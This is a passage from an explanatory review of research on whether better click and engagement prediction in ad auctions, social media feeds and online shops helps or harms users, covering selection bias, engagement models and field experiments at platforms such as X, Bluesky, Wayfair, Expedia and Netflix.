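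If the platform predicts a 70% click rate, both ads appear and users click 40% of the time. The platform then lowers the prediction to 40%, which removes the ad with the lower bid. Users now click 70% of the time, so the platform raises the prediction back to 70%. The process never settles, because every prediction that leads the platform to show an ad differs from the click rate that results.

Calibration and efficiency can also conflict. In another of their examples, users always click the best ad for each query, and the model sorts all the ads into two categories. The platform shows the best ad for every query only if the model predicts a somewhat lower click rate for one category than for the other. But users click every ad shown under those predictions, so a calibrated model would have to predict 100% for both categories.

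McMahan and Muralidharan prove that these problems disappear if the bid and the query add no information about the click rate beyond the prediction. They thought it reasonable to hope that real systems meet this condition, since click models already use information about the query and the ad.

A recent Microsoft study by Somani and colleagues suggests that a similar condition can fail badly. In the study, a model scores how relevant each ad is to a query, and filters then remove many of the ads before the auction. The scores stay calibrated for the remaining ads if the filters use no information about relevance beyond the score. Suppose the model gives a score of 60% to each ad in a group, half of which are relevant 80% of the time and half 40%. If the filters keep a quarter of the better half and three quarters of the worse half, the remaining ads are relevant only 50% of the time, although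 the score was correct for the whole group.

This differs from maximisation bias, which can arise even when the platform selects by the prediction alone. In Fan and colleagues' example, the predictions are right on average for each ad, but users click only half the time when the prediction is 0.6. The predictions are therefore uncalibrated before the platform selects anything. At Microsoft, the scores were well calibrated at first but became much less so after filtering.

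The researchers corrected the scores just before the auction. They compared the scores of about 500,000 ads that had passed the filters with judgements of relevance, and fitted a curve that converts each score into the observed frequency. They then tested the corrected scores for 20 days on 5% of searches in two regions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies, in percentage points.

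| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error when the model produces the score | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Calibration error before the auction, uncorrected | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Calibration error before the auction, corrected | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Change in ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Change in click-through rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Change in quick returns from ads | −1.2% | −2.4% |

Revenue didn't change significantly. Almost all of the original error came from selection among ads with similar scores, so improving the model's calibration before the filters wouldn't have removed it. In simulations on public Criteo data, the average error was roughly ten times larger when the filter used information the model lacked.

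Somani and colleagues describe the result as better auction efficiency, but they didn't measure what the clicks were worth to advertisers. Coverage fell by more than the click-through rate rose, so total clicks may have fallen, and auction welfare could have fallen too. The evidence that users saw fewer irrelevant ads is stronger. The study concerns judged relevance, so click predictions might behave differently.

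### Learning from the ranker's own choices

Selection also affects what a model can learn, because the log contains clicks only on items the platform showed. Suppose an ad with a bid of 100 cents has a true click rate of 8% and competes with a rival worth 6 cents per showing. If the model predicts 4%, the ad never appears, so no clicks arrive to correct the error, and the auction loses 2 cents per showing. If instead the true rate is 4% and the model predicts 8%, the ad wins and soon gets fewer clicks than predicted, which exposes the error. Overestimates tend to correct themselves, while underestimates can persist unless the model learns better from similar ads.

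The log can also contain too few bad matches. *PRECTR-V2* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the items in one search system's training data were highly relevant to the query, because the system rarely showed anything else. But the model has to score many less relevant items when ranking. To add such examples, the researchers copied real ones, lowered the relevance label on each copy, and trained the model to score the copy lower than the original.

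A model can also learn patterns that come from the platform's past choices instead of people's tastes. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this in a model that ranks songs for personalised Spotify playlists. It adds a penalty when the model's internal description of a song carries information about the listener. The model still uses that information, but separately.

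The first test of the method used data from a video app, with an added feature that had no effect on clicks but was correlated with the type of user. The standard model gave a clicked video a higher score than an unclicked one 72.5% of the time, but this fell to 69.1% once the correlation was broken. The new model went only from 72.2% to 72.1%, so it was slightly worse than the standard model on familiar data but clearly better after the change.

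The old and new models performed about equally well on past Spotify data. In a live test with millions of users, the new model increased songs streamed by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. This is strong evidence that accuracy on a platform's own logs isn't enough to tell which predictor will work better in use, at least when success is measured by listening.

Live tests have a related weakness if the competing models learn from each other's data. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Dable, a Korean company that bids for ad space. Dable records a training example only when its model chooses an ad and wins the auction. During a test, the new model usually trains on a shared log, half of which may come from the old model's choices.

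In a simulation, the new model's choices differed from those of an uncontaminated version about eight times as much when it was trained on the whole shared log as when it was trained only on its own half. The best approach was to add to that half only the old model's examples in which both models would have chosen the same ad.

A live test found a difference in the same direction. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 with the uncontaminated model and 9.73 with the one trained on the shared log. But the test covered one advertiser for three days, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Oh and colleagues warn that this kind of interference could lead a company to reject the better of two models.

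Platforms can reduce these problems by changing how they use the log or how they collect it. *MELODI* (2026), which describes a ranking model trained on purchases, acknowledges that its industrial results reflect which items the earlier system showed and where. It suggests giving more weight to items that the system was unlikely to show. If an item had a one in ten chance of appearing, each purchase of it would count ten times. This weighting can't help with items that had no chance of appearing, and a few purchases of rarely shown items can dominate the results.

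The other option it mentions is to show items at random to a small share of users. The platform loses some clicks and revenue but gains data on items that its ranker would never have chosen. McMahan and Muralidharan also recommend experiments that randomly vary which ads appear, to test whether predictions remain calibrated after selection. With such data, a platform could check whether a new model's predictions match the true click rates within each of the old model's categories, as a refinement requires.

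## Models in which clicks and user welfare diverge

Even if a platform predicted exactly how likely each user was to click each item, using those predictions could leave users worse off, because a click is only a proxy for what they gain.

This problem does not arise in the auction theorem because each advertiser has a fixed value for a click, a truthful auction gives the advertiser a reason to report that value, and a single platform does the ranking. Researchers have built models that each drop one of these features, and in all of them better information harms users under some conditions and helps them under others.

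### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that sells to a user who only slowly learns how good its products are. Each product is either good or worthless. Some worthless products are "glossy", which means their faults are hidden for a while. A mobile game, for example, might have impressive graphics and let new players win easily. A user of a worthless product eventually receives bad news that reveals its quality, but not while the gloss lasts.

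The platform chooses which product to offer and charges what the user currently believes it is worth. That estimate rises the longer the user goes without bad news. Users know that some products are glossy and take this into account. The key assumption is that they don't realise the platform can use data on similar people to tell which products are glossy, so they learn nothing from what it chooses to offer.

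Suppose the platform has two games. A good game is worth 100 cents a week to the user, and a bad one is worth nothing. As far as the user knows, each game is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all bad games are glossy, and no good ones are. The platform's data show that game A is glossy and game B isn't, so game A is certainly bad and game B has a two in three chance of being good. The user will pay 50 cents a week for either game at first, and more as time passes without bad news.

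The table shows the average result in cents per week, with earlier weeks counting for more. If bad news arrives about one game, the platform switches the user to the other. (The calculation assumes that bad news about a bad game without gloss arrives at the same rate at which both sides discount the future.)

| How long gloss lasts | Game offered first | Platform | User | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
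| Forever | A | 57.5 | −57.5 | 0 |
| Forever | B | 57.1 | +9.6 | 66.7 |
| Almost no time | A | 58.9 | −25.6 | 33.3 |
| Almost no time | B | 61.6 | +5.1 | 66.7 |

If gloss lasts forever, the platform offers game A, because bad news will never interrupt the payments. Offering A earns it less than half a cent more than offering B would, but costs the user 67 cents. If gloss fades at once, the user would soon discover that A is bad, so the platform earns more by offering B.

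Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally. Before the platform can detect gloss, users break even on average, because the price equals a correct estimate of quality. Once the platform can detect it, the platform's profits rise, and users gain on average if gloss fades quickly enough and lose if it lasts long enough.

A larger range of products increases the harm when gloss lasts a long time and products look about equally good to the user. In the example, each game has a one in four chance of being both bad and glossy. The chance that at least one game is glossy is 44% with two games and 94% with ten. If gloss lasts forever, the platform offers a glossy game whenever it has one, so average total welfare falls from 44 cents a week with two games to less than 5 cents with ten.

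This model drops the assumption that each action has a fixed value. An advertiser's value for a click doesn't depend on which ads the platform shows, but in this model the amount a user will pay depends on what the platform offers. The product's true quality doesn't change, so it is still clear what the user has lost.

That is less clear if the platform can change what people want. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models a seller who can use targeted ads to raise each consumer's valuation by a chosen amount, at a cost. In its example, initial valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 cents. Without ads, the seller charges 50 cents. With the most profitable ads, it charges about 82 cents and persuades many people who originally valued the product at less than that to buy it. Someone whose valuation rises from 70 to 82 cents loses 12 cents by their original valuation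 but breaks even by their new one. Ads designed to benefit consumers would instead make demand more sensitive to price and lead the seller to charge only about 27 cents.

Influence of this kind also makes it harder to tell how good a predictor is. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, point out that a platform can reduce its measured error by pushing people towards what it predicted. If it predicts that 90% of a group will buy running shoes and sends reminders until 90% do, the prediction will look accurate even if only 70% would have bought the shoes unprompted. Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that platforms do this, but their argument means that even perfect predictions don't prove that a platform understands its users.

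### Engagement that users regret

A user can know exactly what a product is worth and still use too much of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl might refill it, although the guest would rather the host took it away.

In their model, the platform wants to make the user happy but can observe only engagement, measured by the number of items the user views in a session. The user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the key assumption is that only the considered side's preferences count. That side decides whether to open the app, correctly anticipating what will happen next. After each item, the impulsive side may lead the user straight to another. The considered side can decide whether to leave only when this doesn't happen.

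Let v be the average value of an item to the user, and w the value of the time it takes. After each item, there is a probability s that the user still has something to gain from continuing, and a probability h that impulse takes over. The averages are then:

session length = 1/(1 − s) + h/(1 − h)

user's benefit = (v − w)/(1 − s) − hw/(1 − h)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the extra items viewed on impulse, which bring no benefit and waste time. If the total benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

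The table shows what happens as the content becomes harder to stop viewing, for a user with v = 3 cents, w = 1 cent and s = 0.5.

| Chance that impulse takes over | Items per session | User's benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 cents |
| 50% | 3 | 3 cents |
| 75% | 5 | 1 cent |
| 80% | 6 | 0 cents |
| 85% | 0 | 0 cents |

A platform that maximises engagement chooses 80%, where sessions are three times as long as at the start and the user gains nothing. Above 80%, the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement always leaves the user with no gain when the platform can vary only the pull of the content.

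Users can gain different amounts from sessions of the same length. If impulse plays no part and s is 0.8, sessions also last five items, but the user gains 10 cents instead of 1. Better engagement prediction helps the platform find content that produces longer sessions, whether or not impulse is what prolongs them.

Content that is hard to stop viewing can also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises steadily from 3 to 5 cents as the chance of impulse rises from 0% to 100%. The user then benefits most at 50%, where a session lasts three items and yields a benefit of 5 cents. But engagement keeps rising until the chance reaches about 88%, where sessions last between nine and ten items and the benefit is again zero.

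Engagement can be a poor measure of user welfare even when users don't act on impulse. Suppose each item takes time worth 1 cent to the user. A short tutorial might solve the user's problem in one item worth 5 cents, for a net gain of 4 cents. A series that takes four items on average, each worth 1.5 cents, brings a net gain of only 2 cents, but a platform that maximizes engagement would prefer it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content only if it either has a stronger impulsive pull or keeps users interested for longer while giving them less value per item.

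Engagement is therefore a good guide when no content is very hard to stop viewing and all content is about equally valuable. Suppose the best content for the user is again two items worth 3 cents each. If the chance of impulse never exceeds 5% and every item's average value is within 0.1 cents of 3, maximising engagement reduces the user's 4-cent benefit by at most 0.56 cents. Better engagement prediction can then do little harm, and it may help a lot by finding content that users want to see more of.

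In this model, the platform has no truthful report of value to rely on, as it would with an advertiser's bid in a truthful auction. A feed uses engagement instead, but a user who watches a fifth video on impulse may not think it was worth watching. If the platform treats all viewing time as equally valuable, its ranking can easily fail the weight-to-value condition.

Clicks and user welfare can diverge regardless of the platform's motives. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) gives the example of a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks those foods. It could predict perfectly what its owner will eat without learning what the owner would like to eat.

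### Better predictors in competition

Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, found that users can lose from better prediction even when providers predict what users want directly, rather than a proxy such as clicks. In their model, a user benefits when their provider predicts correctly. Several providers compete for market share, and each user goes to one that predicts correctly, choosing at random if several do. The key assumption is that all the providers have the same information about users, as they might if they built on the same pretrained model.

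Suppose three video apps each suggest either a comedy or a drama. 60% of users want a comedy and 40% want a drama, but the apps can't tell who wants which. Two apps suggest comedies and get 30% of users each, and the third suggests dramas and gets 40%. The third app has no reason to switch to comedies, because it would then get only a third of users. Every user finds an app that suggests what they want.

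The apps then become able to separate users into two equal groups. In one group, 60% want a drama and 40% a comedy, so the apps again split between the two genres and satisfy everyone. In the other, 80% want a comedy and 20% a drama. An app that suggested dramas to this group would attract only 20% of it, less than the third it gets by suggesting comedies, so all three suggest comedies. The 20% who want a drama, a tenth of all users, no longer have an app that suggests one.

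| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error rate a single app could achieve | 40% | 30% |
| Users for whom every app is wrong | 0% | 10% |

With two options and equally well-known providers, some provider will serve a minority only if the minority's share of its group is above one divided by the number of providers. Better prediction harms users when it pushes a minority's share below this threshold, but further improvement helps once the share is below it. Suppose the three apps could split the second group into a large part in which 90% wanted a comedy and a small part in which 90% wanted a drama. All three would suggest the more popular type in each part, and the share of the group that gets no correct suggestion would fall from 20% to 10%. With only two equally well-known providers, better prediction never harms users in this model, because their overall error rate is always the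 same as a single provider's.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran simulations in which 50,000 photographs represented users and three to eight providers competed to label them. In a task with ten categories, users did better when the providers used image features from the network ResNet18 than from the network VGG16. This was true for every number of providers tested, although a single provider would have made substantially more errors with ResNet18. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the simplest version of the model, but the simulations don't show how common it is in real markets.

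This model drops the assumption of a single ranker. It is still relevant to whether better click prediction is efficient, because platforms usually test a new prediction model on their own users. Such a test could correctly show that the new model makes fewer errors, yet users could be worse off once every platform had adopted a similar one and the alternatives had disappeared.

### Whether users would leave

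Platforms can reply that users are free to leave. A user may bring in revenue for years, so a platform that wastes people's time will eventually lose revenue. It can measure how many users return, train its models to predict that instead of clicks, and ask users what they think.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users are free to leave. This freedom protects them from losing overall but doesn't guarantee them any gain. In the table above, the user who views six items per session keeps returning even though the benefit is zero.

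Retention is more informative when users have different alternatives. Suppose the value of users' time is spread evenly between 0 and 3 cents per item, and the other numbers stay the same. Without impulse, everyone visits and views two items. If the chance of impulse is 75%, only the 40% of users whose time is worth less than 1.2 cents per item still visit, but they view five items each.

| | No impulse | 75% chance of impulse |
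|---|---|---|
| Users who visit | 100% | 40% |
| Items per visitor | 2 | 5 |
| Items per user, including those who stay away | 2 | 2 |
| Average benefit per user | 3.0 cents | 1.2 cents |

A platform that measured only session length would see a large improvement, and one that measured total viewing would see no change. Only the number of visitors falls along with user welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking this number for the same reason, and here a platform that valued retention would choose the better content. The effect might take a long time to appear, since people can use a service for years before giving it up.

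The platform's patience doesn't solve the problem in the model of glossy products. Acemoglu and colleagues already assume that the platform cares about future profits as much as the user cares about future benefits, and it still offers the glossy game because the user will keep paying for it. Caring directly about users could change this. In the two-game example, the glossy game is only slightly more profitable, so the platform would offer game B if it gave a cent of user benefit even 1% of the weight it gave a cent of profit.

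In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, the market works so well before predictions improve because users can switch providers freely and can tell which one is right for them. Afterwards, users who want a drama can't find a better provider by switching.

### Whether users would learn or speak up

The harm from glossy products depends on what users understand about the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues note that fully rational users could treat any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, in which case the platform couldn't exploit its data. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, a Brookings Institution publication on the model, treats users discovering and correcting their mistake as equivalent to the gloss fading quickly. Whether people eventually discover their mistake is an open question. The model can't be used to test this, because it assumes they don't.

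Even for users who understand a feed, changing it may take a lot of effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends Kleinberg and colleagues' approach to users who deliberately skip content to influence what they see next. For example, someone who wants calm music while working might also like a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. If the singer's songs hold the user's attention for 10 minutes and calm music for 4, the user has to skip the singer more than 60% of the time before calm music becomes the more engaging choice.

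Users who skip an item give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that skipping is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the platform effectively trains the rest to suit its own goal. Giving users the option of a small extra effort, such as another click to signal dislike, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. The platform's design therefore partly determines whether users can correct its mistakes.

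Platforms can use surveys to detect conflict between impulse and considered preference. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to spend and comparing that with how long they spent. If a user in the earlier example wanted to view two items but viewed five, the three extra items imply a 75% chance of impulse. A platform can also check whether people report more benefit from longer sessions. If the chance of impulse is higher than the chance of still wanting more, the benefit eventually falls as sessions get longer.

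Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them mainly to find out where engagement is a reliable guide. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop that included people from seven major platforms, concludes that signals other than engagement have much unrealised potential, but the quantity and quality of the data are significant obstacles.

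Surveys would help less in the other two models. A user who hasn't yet discovered that a glossy game is worthless would probably report being satisfied with it. The video apps could learn from a survey that some users wanted a drama, but unless they could identify those users in advance, each app would still attract more people by suggesting a comedy.

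## Experiments on engagement ranking and user welfare

Experiments can show whether real users gain or lose from how a platform ranks posts, but the result depends on what the experimenters change. In the earlier example, a feed had room for either a quiz or a recipe, and the platform weighted clicks by revenue. Users gained more from a click on the recipe, but a new predictor led the platform to show half of them the quiz. The table adds two other ways of choosing a post.

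| How the feed chooses a post | User welfare per showing |
|---|---|
| Newest first, with either post equally likely to be newer | 1.75 cents |
| Revenue weights, old predictor | 2.80 cents |
| Revenue weights, new predictor | 2.25 cents |
| Weights equal to user welfare, new predictor | 2.80 cents |

Suppose the platform now uses revenue weights and the new predictor. If researchers moved some users to a chronological feed, those users would lose 0.50 cents per showing, and the researchers would conclude that ranking helps. If they replaced the revenue weights with welfare weights, users would gain 0.55 cents, and the researchers would conclude that the platform had been ranking for the wrong goal. Both conclusions would be correct, but neither experiment would measure the 0.55 cents that users lost when the platform improved its predictor. To measure that loss, researchers have to keep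 the weights fixed, give one group the old predictor and another the new one, and compare their gains. Most published experiments on social media feeds either turn the ranking off or change its goal.

### Engagement ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter, now X, with 806 users. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. To measure welfare, the researchers asked whether participants wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. They also asked how each tweet made participants feel.

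The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. Effects are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much answers normally vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |
| Felt angry | +0.27 SD |
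| Felt anxious | +0.12 SD |
| Felt sad | +0.09 SD |
| Felt happy | +0.12 SD |
| Opinion of political opponents | −0.17 SD |

People wanted the engagement feed's tweets only slightly more overall, and they wanted its political tweets less. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent therefore seems to have been a poor measure of how much people valued the tweets they saw, especially political ones.

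The audit covers each feed at only one point in time. Participants rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past those they disliked. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed also reflects the algorithm's past influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Neither result measures welfare, because people can engage more without benefiting, and there is no agreed way to say whether a change of opinion is a gain or a loss.

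Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers who run experiments on it know exactly what each feed does. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial William Brady led with 2,000 politically affiliated users during the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. His team randomly assigned each user an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a "diversified" feed the team had designed.

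The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. People who used it overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other party and underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. If we count accurate beliefs as part of user welfare, these users were worse off.

The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that hardly anyone in the trial engaged with the toxic or moralised posts. A small and very active minority produced most of the engagement, and the feed used that engagement to choose posts for everyone else. This suggests that the feed predicted each individual's engagement poorly. A better predictor of engagement might have shown most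 of these users fewer hostile posts, so the trial can't show whether accurate engagement prediction does harm.

### Changing the goal of the ranking

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from people's stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see such tweets, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger than the engagement feed and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. It removed hostility towards the reader's own side but left about as much hostility towards the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and the feed did not become more one-sided.

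The researchers chose these tweets using the participants' own answers, so the feed was bound to do well on that question. A platform would have to predict the answers for posts the user had never rated, and some predictions would be wrong. The exercise therefore shows what ranking for a different goal could achieve with perfect information about 20 tweets, and a real feed would probably achieve less.

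The diversified feed in the Bluesky trial reduced the influence of people who post very often and hold extreme views. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. They also saw less toxic content. Northwestern University describes the feed as designed to lower the chance of toxic posts, whereas Kellogg Insight reports that it made no decisions about content. If the team designed the feed to avoid toxic posts, the fall in toxicity is unsurprising. The result on enjoyment is informative either way, although Bluesky's users lean left and may not be typical.

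Other researchers have used browser extensions to change feeds without a platform's help. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, X and YouTube, which is like giving toxicity a very large negative weight. One of the researchers writes in ProMarket that the experiment involved 742 people for six weeks in 2022, and that the extension hid any text that a model predicted at least two in ten readers would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

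People who saw less toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and an index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD. They also saw and clicked fewer ads on Facebook. They shifted some of their time to other sites, such as Reddit.

The team ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants to find out whether these people were worse off. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers measured welfare by asking participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. If toxic posts were simply more enjoyable, people should have asked for less. The results were mixed, and some toxic posts lowered welfare. Curiosity seems to explain at least part of the extra engagement.

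*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this type. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts likely to interest both groups. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources. The table combines the results for all five.

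| Outcome | Effect of the alternative rankings |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Positive experiences on social media | −0.038 SD |
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 SD |
| Trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Well-being | No effect found |

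If the platforms were already maximising time spent, any other ranking should have reduced it. Time spent on X increased, which suggests that X was either optimising for something else or maximising time spent imperfectly. But people reported slightly worse experiences, so the extra time on X isn't good evidence that they were better off.

The fall in hostility mainly benefits society, and the changes that produced it sometimes made users' experiences worse. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 SD but worsened reported experiences by 0.068 SD. The ranking that favoured compassionate posts and moved down outrage reduced hostility almost as much, by 0.042 SD, without a significant fall in reported experiences. All these effects are small, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues also tested ten main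 outcomes. If those tests were independent and nothing had changed, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result at the 5% level, so the pooled result on hostility is weaker evidence than it appears on its own.

Outside social media, ranking goals sometimes conflict less. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger used a model of how shoppers search to construct three product rankings, one each for revenue, number of sales and consumer welfare. Each ranking raised all three outcomes above the baseline. One reason may be that cheaper and better products gain the most demand from a high position, so placing them there helps buyers and increases the number of sales.

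Job recommendations are a harder case because the person has to both want the job and be able to get it. Ranking jobs only by predicted applications would be like ranking a feed only by predicted clicks. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two field experiments on ranking jobs by the chance of being hired, the job seeker's preferences, or a combination of the two. After the first experiment, the researchers gave preferences a more direct role but kept hiring as the main goal.

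### Personalised rankings in online shops

Instead of personalising their rankings, many online shops can simply show everyone the bestsellers. A bestseller list works like a very coarse predictor that assigns every shopper the same probability of buying a given product. Switching from a bestseller list to a personalised ranking is therefore closer to refining a predictor than switching from a chronological feed is, provided the shop keeps the same goal.

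*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* studies a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some shoppers personalised rankings. Those shoppers searched more and bought more. Donnelly and colleagues then used a model of shoppers' searches to estimate consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to buyers minus what they pay for it and the effort of searching.

They also inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings. The personalised ranking gave some weight to profit as well as to what people were likely to want, and consumer surplus still rose substantially. This is strong evidence that users can benefit from personalised ranking even when it partly serves the platform's interests, though it doesn't separate the effects of better predictions and the weight on profit.

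*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a trial that followed shoppers for longer. It compared personalised with bestseller rankings among 9 million customers of Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, from January 2020 to December 2021. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Regretted impulse purchases would probably have increased returns, so these results suggest that customers who saw personalised rankings bought products that suited them better. Donnelly and colleagues' data also come from Wayfair, so the results of both studies may apply more to furniture shopping than to online shopping in general.

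### Better predictors with the same goal

Korganbekova and Zuber then deliberately made Wayfair's predictions worse. Apple's Safari browser may clear a customer's browsing history after seven days of inactivity. To imitate this, the researchers retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each customer's browsing. The algorithm and its purpose stayed the same, and the full-history version had all the information in the seven-day version and more, as a refinement requires.

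The restriction cut the algorithm's accuracy by nearly 50%. In simulations, consumer welfare was $18 with the restricted algorithm and $25 with the more accurate one, an increase of 39%. Customers who cared most about price and found searching most burdensome lost the most from the restriction, because they either gave up sooner or bought products that suited them less.

This is some of the most direct evidence that better prediction can help users. But no customer shopped with the restricted rankings. The researchers predicted how people would respond, using a model fitted to data from the experiment. The model covers only demand, so it doesn't account for sellers changing their prices.

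Price changes can reverse the result. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Kaye (2025) used data from the travel company Expedia to train four versions of one type of hotel ranking. The first used only hotel features. The second added what the customer had typed into the search, such as length of stay and whether children were coming. The third added the customer's location and the time of the search, and the fourth added past purchases. Kaye trained them on searches where Expedia had shown hotels in random order, so a hotel's usual position on the page couldn't distort the predictions.

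He then simulated the market twice, once with prices fixed and once with hotels free to change them.

| | Change in consumer surplus, as a share of booking revenue |
|---|---|
| Personalised ranking, prices fixed | +2.3% |
| Personalised ranking, hotels adjust prices | −5% |

When a ranking shows each hotel mainly to people who particularly like it, the hotel loses fewer bookings when it raises its price. In the simulation, hotel profits rose by 4.9% and bookings fell by 4.5%. Customers lost about $1.90 for every dollar that hotels gained. Learning the user's city similarly weakened competition in the auction between two pizzerias, but there the pizzerias gained at the platform's expense.

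The size of the loss depends on Kaye's model of how hotels set prices, which no experiment has tested at this scale. Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies that change the ranking for a small share of shoppers, since sellers have little reason to change their prices in response. More detailed data can also affect prices directly. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2017) estimated that consumer surplus would fall by 23% if a company set an individual price for each customer, and that the effect would not consistently rise or fall as the data became more detailed.

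Netflix subscribers pay a fixed fee, so better recommendations can't raise the price of an individual film. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.56 million subscribers that comes close to testing a better predictor against a worse one. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept one group on a frozen version of its recommendation system and gave the other group every improvement it released during that time.

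| Outcome | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end, on the first day | +1.3% |
| Positive ratings | +0.57% |

People found more titles that they liked and more that they watched for a substantial time. But the share of titles with a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these lowered both shares. When they tried to account for this, they couldn't determine whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

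The experiment also changed more than the predictor. Some updates added new data or a new model design, but others changed how much weight the system gave to plays, viewing time and ratings. Netflix had also tested each update separately. If it released only the updates that passed, the experiment measured only their effect, and a company that released every more accurate model might get different results.

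A related study from Netflix compares predictors that differ much more. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the choices of two million US subscribers and simulated what they would watch with other recommendation systems. Engagement would fall by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations. Personalising recommendations at all therefore seems to have increased engagement more than the next decade of improvements did.

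Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what these differences are worth to users. In their model, recommending a title makes people more likely to choose it, but the model doesn't specify why. The recommendation might save someone 20 minutes of searching or draw attention to one title over an equally good one. Engagement in the model would rise by the same amount in either case, but the viewer who was spared the search would gain much more. The researchers treat engagement as a good proxy for what recommendations are worth to Netflix, because it correlates with whether subscribers stay.

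Very few published experiments appear to change only the predictor and also measure user welfare directly. The Netflix experiment changed predictions and goals together, and the Wayfair and Expedia comparisons rely on simulated behaviour. Felekis and colleagues changed the model in a live test at Spotify and found more listening and fewer skipped songs, but they didn't ask listeners whether they were better off.

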